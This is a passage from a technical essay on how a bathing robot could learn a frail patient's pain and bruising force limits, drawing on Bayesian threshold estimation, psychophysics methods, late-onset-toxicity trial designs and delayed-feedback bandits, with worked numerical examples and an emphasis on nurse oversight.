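Even the usual pressure can harm skin. Konya and colleagues cite an earlier trial with older hospital patients, in which three wipes at 23 to 25 mmHg, a pressure nurses routinely use, weakened the skin barrier more than three wipes at 12 to 14 mmHg. Neither pressure caused discomfort. The higher one is about 0.32 N per square centimetre, roughly one eighteenth of the 5.8 N per square centimetre at which the median healthy woman in the pain-onset study felt pain when pressed with a foam disc. A robot that copied ordinary nursing pressure could therefore cause the same damage when wiping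 older skin, and it would receive no complaints to learn from because patients would feel no discomfort.

The most detailed recordings of carers' hands come from Lakshmipathy and colleagues (2026), who made 128 recordings averaging about 17 seconds each. The clinicians washed people seated on a stool in a "mild" and a "strong" version, and each clinician decided for herself what those words meant. In some recordings the person held up their own limb, and in others the clinician lifted it.

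A robot could learn from this dataset how hands follow the shape of a body, which areas a stroke covers and how much people move while being washed. It could learn much less about harm. The recordings contain positions and pressures but no ratings of comfort or pain, and the people washed were aged 22 to 31. A "strong" stroke is therefore evidence of what a clinician thinks a healthy young adult can take. The gloves could not measure shear, and they did not measure the lightest touches reliably. There are no recordings of the hands, chest or pelvis, and only one of a face. Each clinician washed just two people, so it is difficult to tell whether differences in pressure came from the clinician or the patient.

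A robot that washes an arm must also lift it, so it needs a limit on movement. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts which positions a person's right arm can reach without help. The inputs are scores from two standard tests in which an occupational therapist watches someone grasp objects, pour water or touch the back of their head. One neural network condenses the scores into four numbers. A second uses these numbers to estimate whether the person can reach a position defined by the angles of the shoulder and elbow.

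To train the networks, the researchers fitted 11 healthy people aged 20 to 30 with elastic bands that imitated the effects of conditions such as stroke and multiple sclerosis. The system predicted reach in new people better than a model that ignored the scores. The scores identified the kind of limitation, but they did not help the system distinguish between people with the same condition.

The positions the woman reaches by herself are a reasonable first range for lifting her arm. However, the volunteers had healthy shoulders restricted by elastic, so the data include no inflamed or unstable joints. The system cannot predict whether the robot would hurt her by lifting her arm beyond her own reach, and it does not predict how much force her skin can bear.

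### Turning a reaction into probabilities

Once the robot has a prior, it needs to know how likely each reaction would be if her threshold were 10 N, 20 N or 50 N. A response curve gives the answer. In the formula below, T is her pain onset, since that is what winces and complaints depend on, and f is the force of the stroke:

P(reaction) = g + (1 − g − m) / (1 + exp(−(ln f − ln T) / w))

Here g is the false-alarm rate for strokes far below her threshold, and m is the miss rate for strokes far above it. The curve rises gradually between these extremes because the same force may hurt on one stroke and not on the next, and the width w describes how gradual the rise is. When w is very small, the curve becomes a step, equal to g below the threshold and 1 − m above it.

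After each stroke, the program multiplies the prior probability of every possible threshold by the chance of the observed reaction if that threshold were correct, then divides by the total so the results add up to 100%. It uses the chance of a wince for "a wince at 22 N" and one minus the chance of a complaint for "no complaint at 15 N". Both observations are censored, meaning they don't reveal the exact threshold, but each makes some thresholds more plausible.

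The example below uses the step curve and the upper-arm distribution for women, with assumed error rates. The woman complains aloud after half of the painful strokes and 1% of the painless ones, and the camera detects a wince after half of the painful strokes and 10% of the painless ones. The two reactions are independent. At 22 N, the program uses only her wince.

| Her pain onset | Prior | Chance of no complaint at 15 N | Chance of a wince at 22 N | Product | Posterior |
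|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 N | 1.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0043 | 3.4% |
| 15–22 N | 5.8% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0285 | 22.9% |
| 22–30 N | 14.4% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0142 | 11.4% |
| 30–40 N | 25.1% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0248 | 19.9% |
| 40–55 N | 29.0% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0288 | 23.1% |
| Over 55 N | 24.1% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0238 | 19.1% |

The prior for the second row is the share of women hurt by 22 N (7.5%) minus the share hurt by 15 N (1.7%). The products add up to 0.1244, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column.

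With these error rates, the probability that her threshold lies between 15 and 22 N is only 23%. The two observations would prove that it does only if she always winced when a touch hurt and never otherwise. The wince raises the chance that 22 N hurts her from 7.5% to 26%, but it was still more likely a false alarm. The chance that her threshold is under 15 N has also doubled, even though she didn't react at 15 N, because she is more likely to wince at 22 N if her threshold is anywhere below that force.

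Under the same assumptions, she rarely complains without a reason, so if she had instead said "that hurts" at 22 N, the chance that 22 N hurts her would have risen to 78%.

### Which force should the robot treat as her limit?

The average of the posterior in the table is 40 N, down from 46 N before the two strokes. A robot that used the average as its limit could press with 40 N on a woman who may have just winced in pain at 22 N. The same posterior gives a 58% chance that 40 N hurts her.

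The average is a poor limit because it treats errors in both directions as equally bad. Suppose each newton above her threshold costs a points and each newton below it costs b. Raising the limit slightly adds a cost of a if her threshold is lower than the limit, and saves b if it is higher. The two balance when

a × P(T < limit) = b × P(T > limit)

and therefore when P(T < limit) = b / (a + b). If a newton too much is 19 times as bad as a newton too little, the best limit is the force with a 1 in 20 chance of hurting her, known as the 5th percentile. In the example, the 5th percentile fell from 20 N before the two strokes to 16 N after them. At the 1st percentile, the limit would be 11 N.

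The 5% here is the chance that her threshold is below the limit, not the share of strokes that hurt. If her threshold is below the limit, every stroke at that force may hurt her. In a care home with 100 such patients, the robot would use a painful limit with about five of them. Choosing the percentile therefore requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which can't be derived mathematically.

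Liu and colleagues tested similar caution in simulation. A "conservative" version of their system treated an arm position as reachable only if the predicted probability that the person could reach it was at least 95%. More tasks succeeded with this version than with the less cautious one, but the simulated people had less to do for themselves.

The robot should press only as hard as the job requires, even when the person's limit is higher. Konya and colleagues put lipstick and iodine on the forearms of 50 young adults and found that three wipes with a disposable towel at 5 to 10 mmHg removed at least 80% of both. Over 20 square centimetres, that pressure amounts to a force of 1.3 to 2.7 N. The robot may never need to come close to 16 N for ordinary wiping, so the estimate matters more when the robot holds or lifts her.

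Keeping the estimate separate from the software that moves the arm also helps. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after release, describes a controller that receives the safe force limit as an input. Its developers varied this limit at random between 5 and 15 N during training, so the robot can follow a new limit without retraining. The survey warns that a wrongly learned preference can become a safety problem once a robot applies force. If the limit is separate, a nurse can at least see it and lower it.

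### How much do four silent strokes prove?

Suppose the robot had wiped four times at 22 N and the woman had said nothing. If 22 N hurts her and she has a 50% chance of complaining about each painful stroke, independent of the others, the chance that she stays silent all four times is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Her silence would therefore lower the chance that 22 N hurts her from 7.5% to 0.5%, and the robot might reasonably press a little harder.

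But in the earlier mix of patients, half never complain and the other half complain about one painful stroke in five. If she comes from that mix and 22 N hurts her, the chance that she stays silent through four strokes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 70%. Four silences therefore lower the chance that 22 N hurts her only from 7.5% to 5.6%.

The same four strokes have produced estimates that differ tenfold, depending on how often the robot assumes she reports pain, and it cannot check that assumption during those strokes. The program should therefore estimate her reporting rate together with her threshold, which it could do with a two-dimensional grid of possible thresholds and reporting rates. Her silence would then count partly as evidence that the stroke did not hurt and partly as evidence that she does not report pain.

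### Methods from the psychology laboratory

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure the weakest taste or the faintest movement that someone can detect, because volunteers can give only a limited number of answers before they get tired. One of their solutions, QUEST, works much like the grid above. It starts with a prior, presents a stimulus at the current best estimate of the threshold, updates all the probabilities after the answer, and repeats.

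QUEST is efficient because it uses all of a person's answers, not just the last one. In *Rapid Estimation of Gustatory Sensitivity Thresholds with SIAM and QUEST*, it needed fewer than half as many trials as another method to measure how well people could taste something, and it handled inconsistent answers better. *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults* used QUEST because long tests are difficult for older people, and limited each measurement to 64 trials.

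A related procedure, the psi method, calculates how much the answer to each possible stimulus is likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty, then presents the most informative stimulus. *Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the Stop-Signal Task* explains how this method finds thresholds in relatively few trials. The method can also estimate how steeply the response curve rises. However, *The respiratory cycle modulates distinct dynamics of affective and perceptual decision-making* used 50 trials for each threshold, which is still a lot for someone who is sick.

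These procedures also rely on far better answers than a care robot gets. In *A novel computational approach to pain perception modelling within a Bayesian framework*, volunteers reported whether they felt electrical stimuli, in two series of 40 trials. The paper sets both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at 1%, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that the stimulus is well above the threshold by about 100, and a "no" divides them by about 100. With the error rates assumed here, a wince multiplies the odds by only 5, and the absence of a wince divides them by 1.8.

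A robot cannot copy the way these procedures choose stimuli either. They learn fastest near the threshold, but a robot that kept pressing near the woman's pain onset would hurt her repeatedly. It can update its estimate as they do and use a more cautious rule to choose the force. It also should not use the average of the posterior, QUEST's usual final estimate, as her limit, because overestimating the limit could hurt her. *Association between Genetic Variation in the TAS2R38 Bitter Taste Receptor and Propylthiouracil* used that average as each person's threshold for a bitter substance, which is sensible because an error in either direction is harmless there.

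Robots can learn some personal settings much faster. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), people chose between pairs of handshakes that differed in size, speed and stiffness. After ten choices each, 19 of 25 participants were happy with the result. *Estimating Haptic Parameters from Human Preferences* (Toraman, 2026) used a similar method to match the feel of a small motorised device to a reference, and tested whether users' descriptions sped up the search. A robot could find a pleasant washing speed this way, but such choices do not show where harm begins.

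No care robot has yet been shown to use QUEST or the psi method to learn how hard it may press on a person.

### Can evidence from one arm help with a leg?

If the robot estimated the threshold at each place on the body separately, it would need reactions from dozens of places. But people who are sensitive on the arm are probably somewhat more sensitive elsewhere too, so the robot can use a reaction at one place to adjust its estimates for others. How much it should adjust them depends on the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the thresholds at two places are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

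For the upper-arm bone and the thigh muscle, the women's medians and spreads from the pain-onset study give this rough rule:

expected ln T(thigh) = 4.39 + ρ × (0.29 / 0.25) × (ln T(arm) − 3.72)

Suppose the robot knew that the woman's threshold on the arm was exactly 22 N, about half the median. If arm and thigh thresholds are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the best guess for her thigh is still the population median of 81 N. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the best guess drops to 39 N. With ρ = 0.5, an invented but more plausible value, it drops to 56 N.

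The arm measurement therefore changes the best guess for the thigh a lot but removes little of the uncertainty. The spread of possible values is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces it by only 13%. To estimate ρ, researchers need repeated measurements at several places on the same people, preferably people like the patients.

Sharing signals between body parts can also go wrong when the cause of a signal is local. After a stroke, one arm may be numb and the other normal, so if the person doesn't react to pressure on the numb arm, the robot should not raise the limit for either arm. A bruised elbow should lower the limit at the elbow without making the robot wash the whole body too lightly. The robot would be safer if it applied signs of pain to other body parts more readily than signs of comfort.

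A care home could also pool evidence between residents. After the robot had washed 50 of them, their estimated thresholds would make a more suitable prior for the next resident than thresholds from working-age volunteers. But if many residents put up with pain in silence, the robot will overestimate their thresholds, and its prior for the next resident will be too high as well. Someone would have to check the pooled estimates against careful measurements on residents who can report pain reliably.

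### Limits that change

Even a good estimate goes out of date. *PrioriTouch* notes that what people find comfortable changes with posture, clothing and fatigue. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating their assessments when someone's abilities are changing. A program that gives a complaint from last winter as much weight as one from this morning will react too slowly when an illness gets worse.

The usual remedy is to let the uncertainty grow between washes. In an invented example, the robot's best estimate of a patient's threshold is 40 N, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the natural-log scale. The 5th percentile is then 40 × exp(−1.645 × 0.2), or about 29 N. If her threshold typically drifts by 0.1 a day on the log scale, the standard deviation after a week without a wash is √(0.2² + 7 × 0.1²), or about 0.33. The best estimate is still 40 N, but the 5th percentile has fallen to about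 23 N, so the robot is gentler after the gap. The right rate of drift for a frail patient is unknown.

Widening the estimate is safer than moving it back towards the population average. If the robot has learned that a woman's pain begins at 15 N, below the average, moving back would slowly raise its estimate of her limit while she was away, and the robot would have to hurt her again to correct it.

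Different causes of drift need different treatment:

- An infection, a fall or a new medicine can change her limit overnight. Gradual widening is too slow for this, so a carer should be able to return the robot to its most cautious setting.
- Painkillers raise the force at which she feels pain but do not strengthen her skin. The robot should not raise her limit because of silence after a dose, and it needs to know when the dose wears off.
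- Fatigue may lower her tolerance during the day, or make her too tired to complain. A separate estimate for morning and evening would help only if she reacts often enough to fill in both.
- Repeated rubbing can make the same patch sore within one wash. The pain-onset study left at least 45 seconds between slow presses, while a robot may return to the same spot after two seconds. It should lower the limit for that patch as the strokes add up, or stop after the three wipes that removed most of the dirt in the tests by Konya and colleagues.

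### When the prior comes from healthy adults

The upper-arm distribution gives only a 0.34% chance that a woman's pain begins below 10 N. That may be right for a healthy woman of 40, but the true chance could be much higher for frail patients with sore, swollen arms.

Suppose such a patient says "that hurts" at 10 N, with the same error rates for spoken complaints as before. Using the healthy prior, the robot calculates only a 15% chance that the stroke hurt her and concludes that she was probably complaining about something else. If one in ten such patients has a threshold below 10 N, the correct figure is 85%. The robot heard her complaint and calculated correctly, but dismissed it because the prior was wrong.

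More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. A second large study, which DGUV lists as completed in 2014, measured pain thresholds at 29 places on the body in 100 people, but they too were healthy and none was older than 66.

An engineer can make the prior more cautious by mixing in a second, more sensitive group. For example, the engineer could assume that four patients in five resemble the women in the study and that one in five has half the usual threshold. These invented proportions lower the 5th percentile before the first stroke from 20 N to about 14 N. The grid of possible thresholds must also extend nearly to zero. If it starts at 15 N, the program can never correctly estimate the threshold of a patient whose pain begins at 8 N, however often she complains, because a probability of zero stays zero after every update.

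Even perfect reports of pain would not protect the woman from the earlier example, who bruises at 25 N but feels no pain until 41 N. If the robot starts with the healthy prior and always presses exactly at its 5th-percentile limit, it first presses at 20 N. She reports no pain, so the robot rules out every lower pain threshold and raises its limit to 24 N. When she reports no pain at 24 N, it raises the limit to 26 N, so after two correct updates it presses hard enough to bruise her.

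## How can a robot learn from harm that appears hours or days later?

The woman who bruises at 25 N but feels no pain until 41 N cannot warn the robot during a wash that it is bruising her. The only sign is a mark on her arm, which somebody may find a day or two later. The robot then has to work out which earlier grip or stroke caused it. Until the mark appears, the robot has to keep choosing a force for each new wash.

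### How long harm takes to show

A skin tear usually bleeds at once, so carers can often tell what caused it, but bruises are harder to trace. *The life cycle of bruises in older adults* (Mosqueda, Burnight and Liao, 2005) reports daily examinations of 101 people, average age 83, for up to six weeks. Nearly 90% of their accidental bruises were on the arms and legs, which a washing robot would handle most. The bruises stayed visible for 4 to 41 days, about 12 on average, according to *Bruising as a Forensic Marker of Physical Elder Abuse*, a report to the US Department of Justice.

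The colour of a bruise doesn't show how old it is, because a bruise could have any colour from the first day (*Bruising color handout*, a summary of the same study). Fewer than a quarter of the people with bruises remembered how they got them. If nobody examined the woman's arm before the robot's first wash, a bruise found the next morning could be two weeks old.

A bruise can also become more visible for several days. *Pulsed Photothermal Radiometric Depth Profiling of Bruises* measured eight bruises with laser pulses. With green light, which reaches only the upper part of a bruise, the signal peaked three to six days after the injury. The paper suggests that the blood pigment needed that long to spread towards the surface. A photograph taken the next day may therefore miss a deep bruise or make it look minor.

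Muscle soreness follows a more regular course. It typically appears 12 to 24 hours after unfamiliar exercise in which muscles lengthen under load, peaks between 24 and 72 hours, and disappears within five to seven days, according to *Eccentric Muscle Contractions*. A patient's muscles might also lengthen under load if she braced herself while the robot bent her arm, but these figures come from exercise, not from being washed. Soreness is also a poor guide to the amount of muscle damage.

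Pressure injuries are the easiest to miss. According to the case report *Pressure sore at an unusual site*, damage under bony places starts after between one hour and four to six hours of sustained loading. Bleeding may then take up to 48 hours to become visible, according to *A comprehensive analysis of multi-circulatory disorders in early pressure injury*. *Deep Tissue Pressure Injury or an Imposter?*, a leaflet from the US National Pressure Injury Advisory Panel, shows purple or blistered skin 24, 48 and 72 hours after operations or other long periods in one position. Pain and a change in skin temperature often come before the change in colour. But people with dulled sensation typically don't notice the injury, and sometimes its first sign is a deep wound (MSD Manuals, *Pressure Injuries*).

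### Why delay makes learning harder

Suppose the robot grips the woman's arm with 20 N on Monday and adds 2 N after each day without a complaint. On Thursday it reaches 26 N and bruises her. If the bruise takes 48 hours to appear, the robot will grip her with 28 N on Friday before anyone sees it. With a slower increase, the robot would exceed her limit by less, but it would still use a harmful force at least twice before the first bruise appeared.

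By the time somebody finds a mark, many contacts could have caused it. A robot that makes 200 strokes a day makes 600 in three days. In that time, carers may also have helped the person out of bed, a nurse may have put a blood-pressure cuff on her arm, and she may have knocked it on the bed rail. A sore heel is more likely to come from hours on a mattress than from a few minutes in the robot's hand.

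Some of her bruises would have happened without the robot. Suppose knocks and ordinary care give her a 6% chance of a new bruise on that arm in any three days, and the robot's grip adds another 3 percentage points. The grip then causes only one in three of those bruises. If the program attributed all of them to the grip, it would overestimate the danger threefold and might hold her arm too loosely. It would never learn that the grip was harmful if it attributed them all to the carers.

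Carers could estimate this background rate by recording her bruises for several weeks before the robot starts work. They could also let the robot hold only one arm and compare the bruises on each, then switch arms in case she tends to knock one more often.

### A method from cancer trials

No published care robot appears to learn from injuries found after a session. The robots built by Wu and colleagues react to force at the moment of contact. The simulated bathing tests by He and colleagues also measure only the contact itself, and the researchers stress that their scores are not clinically validated measures of care.

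Cancer doctors have a more developed method for a similar problem. In a phase I trial, they look for the highest dose of a new treatment that causes serious side effects in no more than an acceptable share of patients. One approach, the continual reassessment method, updates the estimated risk of every dose as results come in. But the next patient can't join until follow-up of earlier patients is complete, and radiation damage can take six months or more to appear.

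Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, changed the method so that patients still under observation count in part. They called the new version the time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM. In their simulations, it was about as safe and accurate as the old one, and a trial that could have taken 12 years took two to four.

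van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, explain how it works. It starts with a dose-harm curve, such as

F(d, β) = d^exp(β)

Here F is the probability of harm during the whole observation period, and d is the doctors' initial estimate of that probability for a given dose. The unknown number β adjusts the estimates for all doses together. If β is 0, the initial estimates were right. If β is negative, every dose is more harmful than expected, and if it is positive, every dose is less harmful.

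Each patient then gets a weight. A patient who has been under observation for time t out of a total period T, without harm so far, gets

w = t / T

A patient who has suffered harm gets a weight w of 1 straight away. To calculate how well each possible β fits the results, the program multiplies together one factor per patient. The factor is wF for a patient who has suffered harm and 1 − wF for a patient who has not. If F is 20%, a patient who is halfway through the period without harm has a factor of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The program then combines the product for each β with a prior for β, much as the robot did with her pain threshold.

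The next patient gets the highest dose whose estimated risk is below the target or, in some trials, the one whose estimated risk is closest to it. Doctors usually raise the dose only one level at a time, and only after a minimum number of patients have spent a minimum time on the current dose.

### Three ways to count a wash without a bruise

The same calculation can use grip forces instead of doses, washes instead of patients, and an observation period of 72 hours. In this invented example, the robot chooses among three forces and considers three possible curves, with exponents of ½, 1 and 2. Before the first wash, it assigns the curves probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼.

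| Grip force | Risk if she bruises easily | Risk if she bruises as expected | Risk if she rarely bruises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 15 N | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
| 20 N | 30% | 9% | 0.81% |

The robot may use the highest force whose average risk is at most 10% per wash. A 10% limit is far too high for a real patient, but it keeps the example short. At the start, the average risk is 7.0% at 15 N and 12.2% at 20 N, so the robot grips her arm with 15 N.

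It does this at the same time on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and no bruise appears. On Thursday, just before the next wash, 72 hours have passed since Monday's wash, 48 since Tuesday's and 24 since Wednesday's. Their weights are therefore 1, ⅔ and ⅓. If she bruises easily, the chance of seeing no mark by now is

(1 − 0.2) × (1 − ⅔ × 0.2) × (1 − ⅓ × 0.2) ≈ 0.65

For the other two curves it is about 0.92 and 0.997. The update lowers the chance that she bruises easily from 25% to about 19%, and lowers the average risk at 20 N to 10.6%. That risk is still above 10%, so the robot stays at 15 N for another day.

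A less patient robot would count each wash as harmless if no mark had appeared yet. A more patient one would ignore each wash until its 72 hours were over. If no bruise ever appears, the three robots reach 20 N on different days:

| How the robot counts a wash without a mark | Risk at 20 N on Thursday | Risk at 20 N on Friday | First wash at 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, at once | 9.8% | – | Thursday |
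| By the share of 72 hours that has passed | 10.6% | 9.8% | Friday |
| Only after 72 hours | 11.3% | 10.5% | Saturday |

Suppose Wednesday's grip bruised her and the mark appears on Thursday afternoon. The robot that waits the least had already gripped her with 20 N that morning. If she bruises easily, the stronger grip raised her risk for that one wash from 20% to 30%. The robot with partial weights used 15 N again. When its program attributes the bruise to Wednesday's wash, the estimated risk for Friday rises to 22% at 20 N and 14% at 15 N, so the robot drops to 10 N, where the estimated risk is 6.5%.

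If 15 N is too weak to hold her arm securely, waiting prolongs that problem. Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest checking whether waiting is worthwhile by calculating the next dose twice, first as if all the pending patients will suffer harm and then as if none will. If both calculations give the same dose, waiting gains nothing. On Thursday the results differ, because the robot would go up to 20 N if Tuesday's and Wednesday's washes both left no marks, and down if both left bruises. It therefore makes sense to stay at 15 N until more is known.

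The example differs from the usual trial calculation only in averaging the risk over all three curves. Van Werkhoven and colleagues instead put the average β into a single curve. With these numbers, their shortcut would give a risk of 7.6% at 20 N on Thursday and allow the increase. It is less cautious here because it understates how much the chance that she bruises easily adds to the risk.

### Where the drug method fits badly

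The weight t/T assumes that harm is equally likely to show at any time during the period. If most marks appear late, the formula gives too much weight to a day without one. Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026), in *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, point out that a trial can then raise its dose too aggressively. Suppose only 10% of bruises show within 24 hours and 50% within 48. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5 instead of ⅓ and ⅔, the risk at 20 N on Friday would be 10.1%, and the robot would wait until Saturday.

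Doctors can choose other weights. In one lung-cancer trial that van Werkhoven and colleagues describe, the first three months of a year's observation received half the weight because some side effects come early and others late. But such choices are often based on little data. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reviewed 61 trials that used TITE-CRM. More than half used the simple t/T weights, and 57% did not report when the serious side effects occurred.

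A robot also collects observations much faster than a trial recruits patients. Polley (2011), in *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, simulated trials with fast recruitment and late side effects. The standard method raised doses too aggressively and exposed a considerable number of patients to toxic doses. Rules that paused recruitment made the trials much safer. Bekele, Ji and colleagues (2008), in *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials*, proposed pausing recruitment whenever the predicted risk for future patients is too high.

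The danger is worse if the robot treats every stroke as a separate patient. One hour after a wash of 200 strokes, each stroke has a weight of 1/72. Together they count as much as 2.8 strokes whose effects carers have watched for the full three days, although few bruises would have appeared yet. The robot should therefore treat the whole wash of one body area as a single observation.

Light strokes can also add up. *PK/PD-integrated Bayesian platform design for phase II dose regimen optimization* (2026) models harm from intense early exposure separately from harm that builds up over repeated doses. A robot could likewise keep one estimate for the hardest press and another for the total rubbing on each patch of skin. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (Lee, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) extends TITE-CRM to limit moderate side effects as well as severe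 ones. A care robot could have one limit for redness that lasts until the next day and a much stricter one for bruises.

Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, compared eight designs in simulation. One of the two most promising was a version of TITE-CRM that uses actual dose values instead of initial risk estimates. Its curve would suit a robot that measures force f in newtons:

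F(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁f)))

The program estimates both a₀ and a₁, so it can learn how steeply the risk rises as well as how high it is.

The acceptable level of harm is harder to transfer from radiotherapy to washing. *Re-evaluating previous dose and allowing increasing recovery (REPAIR)*, a protocol for repeat radiotherapy to the chest, allows a predicted risk of severe side effects of up to 35%. Cancer patients may accept that risk for a treatment they badly need, but nobody should accept it for a wash. A much lower limit takes longer to check. If n independent washes leave no mark, the 95% upper bound on the risk per wash is roughly 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1% therefore takes about 300 washes without a mark, or ten months of daily washing, and her skin may change in that time.

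A care robot needs a force limit for one person, whereas a drug trial uses evidence from different patients to choose a dose for a whole group, some of whom the dose will harm. The robot's washes are also not independent, because rubbing on Monday can weaken the skin the robot wipes on Tuesday. Evidence from similar patients could improve the first estimate of the limit, but it cannot show that a force is safe for that person.

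### Why a small average loss does not protect one person

Computer scientists study learning from delayed evidence in bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options and can learn how good each one is only by trying it. For a washing robot, the options could be K different forces. Each wash would score between 0 and 1, depending on how clean and unharmed it left the patient.

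The usual measure of failure is regret, the number of points lost by not using the best force from the start. After T washes it is

R = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the average score of the best force and μ_t is the average score of the force in wash t.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds a limited amount to regret when each option's results vary randomly around a stable average, but multiplies regret when the results can change in any way. Their model assumes that every late result is labeled with the choice it belongs to.

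Bruises have no such label. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied this harder case, in which the program sees only the sum of whatever results arrive in each round. They mention medical treatment as an example, because doctors may not know which of several past treatments changed a patient's health. If the delays have a known limit and a known average E[τ], and the limit is not too long, regret grows no faster than

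√(K T log K) + K × E[τ]

up to a constant factor. For three forces, a year of daily washes and an average delay of three days, the first term is about 35 and the second is 9. The delay therefore adds only about a quarter to the bound.

The program uses one option for a long time before switching, so most results that arrive during that time belong to the current option. After comparing the options, it drops those that did clearly worse and ignores the results from a transition period, so that late results do not distort the next comparison. A robot that followed this plan might grip the woman with 10 N for three weeks, 15 N for the next three and 20 N for three more. If 20 N bruises her, the robot would go on bruising her for the full three weeks before it compared the results.

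The theorem still holds, because it limits the total loss and does not rule out any particular wash. The average loss per wash approaches zero over the years, but she has already been bruised. The scoring also doesn't reflect how serious an injury is. A wash can lose at most 1 point, so a torn arm counts no more than 100 washes that were slightly too soft and lost 0.01 points each.

Some of these programs also treat missing results in a way that would be dangerous in care. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) analyses a program that gives each missing result the best possible score until the real one arrives. The program therefore tends to keep trying options it has little data on, which is useful when mistakes do little harm. A washing robot that worked this way would score every recent wash as perfect. A care robot should instead assume that harm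 may still appear.

Han also proves that no program can learn well if certain results never arrive. Han constructs a set of problems that differ only in those missing results. A program receives the same reports in all of them, so in at least one its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The same would happen if the bruises caused by one force never reached the robot's records, and better software could not make up for the missing skin checks.

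### Which records would the robot need?

To link a bruise to a robot's grip, a care home would need records of the robot's contact with the patient, the condition of the patient's skin, and everything else that might have bruised it.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Force log | Time, place on the body, force into and along the skin, contact area, duration, and the limit in use |
| Skin check | Time, areas examined, marks, warmth, pain, and whether the carer found nothing |
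| Body map | Position and size of each mark, with photographs, on the same map as the robot's contacts |
| Care log | Lifts, falls, injections, blood-pressure cuffs and new medicines |

The force log can rule out possible causes as well as suggest them. If the robot never touched the outer forearm in the days before a bruise appeared there, its grip is an unlikely cause. The care log will be less complete, because no carer can write down every touch, but recording even just the time of each lift would help.

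The skin checks could follow the method of Ruppe, Brunight and Mosqueda (2003), who examined older people from head to toe every day and recorded the location, colour and size of each new bruise. With daily checks, a new mark must have become visible since the previous day, even if its colour can't be used to tell its age. Repeated photographs can also help to distinguish a bruise, which turns yellow and green within days, from a deep pressure injury, which may blister or open. NPIAP lists bruises, skin tears and long-term friction damage among the conditions that people can mistake for such injuries.

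*Pressure Injuries in Medically Complex Children* found no clear evidence on how often carers should check the skin, but mentions a recommendation to examine it daily at bath time. If a robot does the washing, the carer should check before the wash, so that old marks are not blamed on the robot. Even in one children's hospital, staff completed an average of only 81% of the daily examinations in paediatric intensive care and 50% in neonatal intensive care.

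The robot must therefore distinguish "no mark" from "nobody looked". Its weight for a wash should depend on the last skin check, not on the clock:

w = A(t) × q

Here A(t) is the share of marks that would have appeared by the time of that check, and q is the chance that the carer would notice one. If half of all bruises appear within 48 hours and the carer notices 80% of them, a check at 48 hours that finds no mark has a weight of 0.4. If nobody has checked since the wash, the weight is zero, however many days have passed.

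The value of q will differ between patients. Nurses interviewed for *Community Nurses' Experiences Assessing Early‐Stage Pressure Injuries* reported that early pressure damage is harder to see on dark skin, where people may miss it or mistake it for bruising. If the robot used the same q for everyone, it would raise its force too readily on patients with dark skin.

A wash that stops early also needs a lower weight. In the lung-cancer trial, patients who took less than 80% of the planned drug and had no serious side effects counted for less, but a serious side effect always counted in full. The robot could likewise give less weight to an unfinished wash if no serious harm follows, and count any serious harm in full.

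Trial staff also keep the data and code behind every dose decision so that others can inspect them. Van Werkhoven and colleagues warn against following the recommended dose blindly. A nurse should likewise be able to see which washes and skin checks led the robot to propose a higher force, and be able to refuse the increase.

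## How much discomfort may a robot cause in order to learn?

When a robot proposes a firmer grip, the nurse has to weigh the risk of hurting the woman now against the chance to hold her arm more securely at every future wash. An exploratory error is discomfort or injury that a robot causes by testing whether a force is acceptable.

The patient bears all the discomfort of such an error, but she may never benefit from it. She might leave the care home before she has had enough better washes to make up for it, and the robot's maker might use what it learned from her to improve other people's care.

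### When is a trial worth its cost?

Suppose the robot holds her arm with 10 N and could try 12 N. In this invented example, a slightly better wash counts as a gain of 1 point, a painful grip as a loss of 20, and a skin tear as a loss of 5,000. What the robot learns stays useful for 30 washes, after which her health may have changed. There is a 95% chance that 12 N is fine, a 4% chance it hurts and a 1% chance it tears her skin.

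The expected gain is 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 points. The expected harm is 0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 50.8 points, so the trial loses 22.3 points on average, although it usually goes well. If robots tried this with 100 such patients, about 95 would get better washes and one would have a torn arm.

A nurse could look at the arm first. Suppose we subtract 5 points for the time and bother, and the nurse spots four out of five arms that would tear and rejects no others.

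| Choice | Expected gain | Expected harm | Cost of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try 12 N now | 28.5 | 50.8 | 0 | −22.3 |
| Try 12 N only if the nurse approves | 28.5 | 10.8 | 5 | +12.7 |
| Stay at 10 N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the woman whether her arm is sore today could help in the same way, if she answers truthfully.

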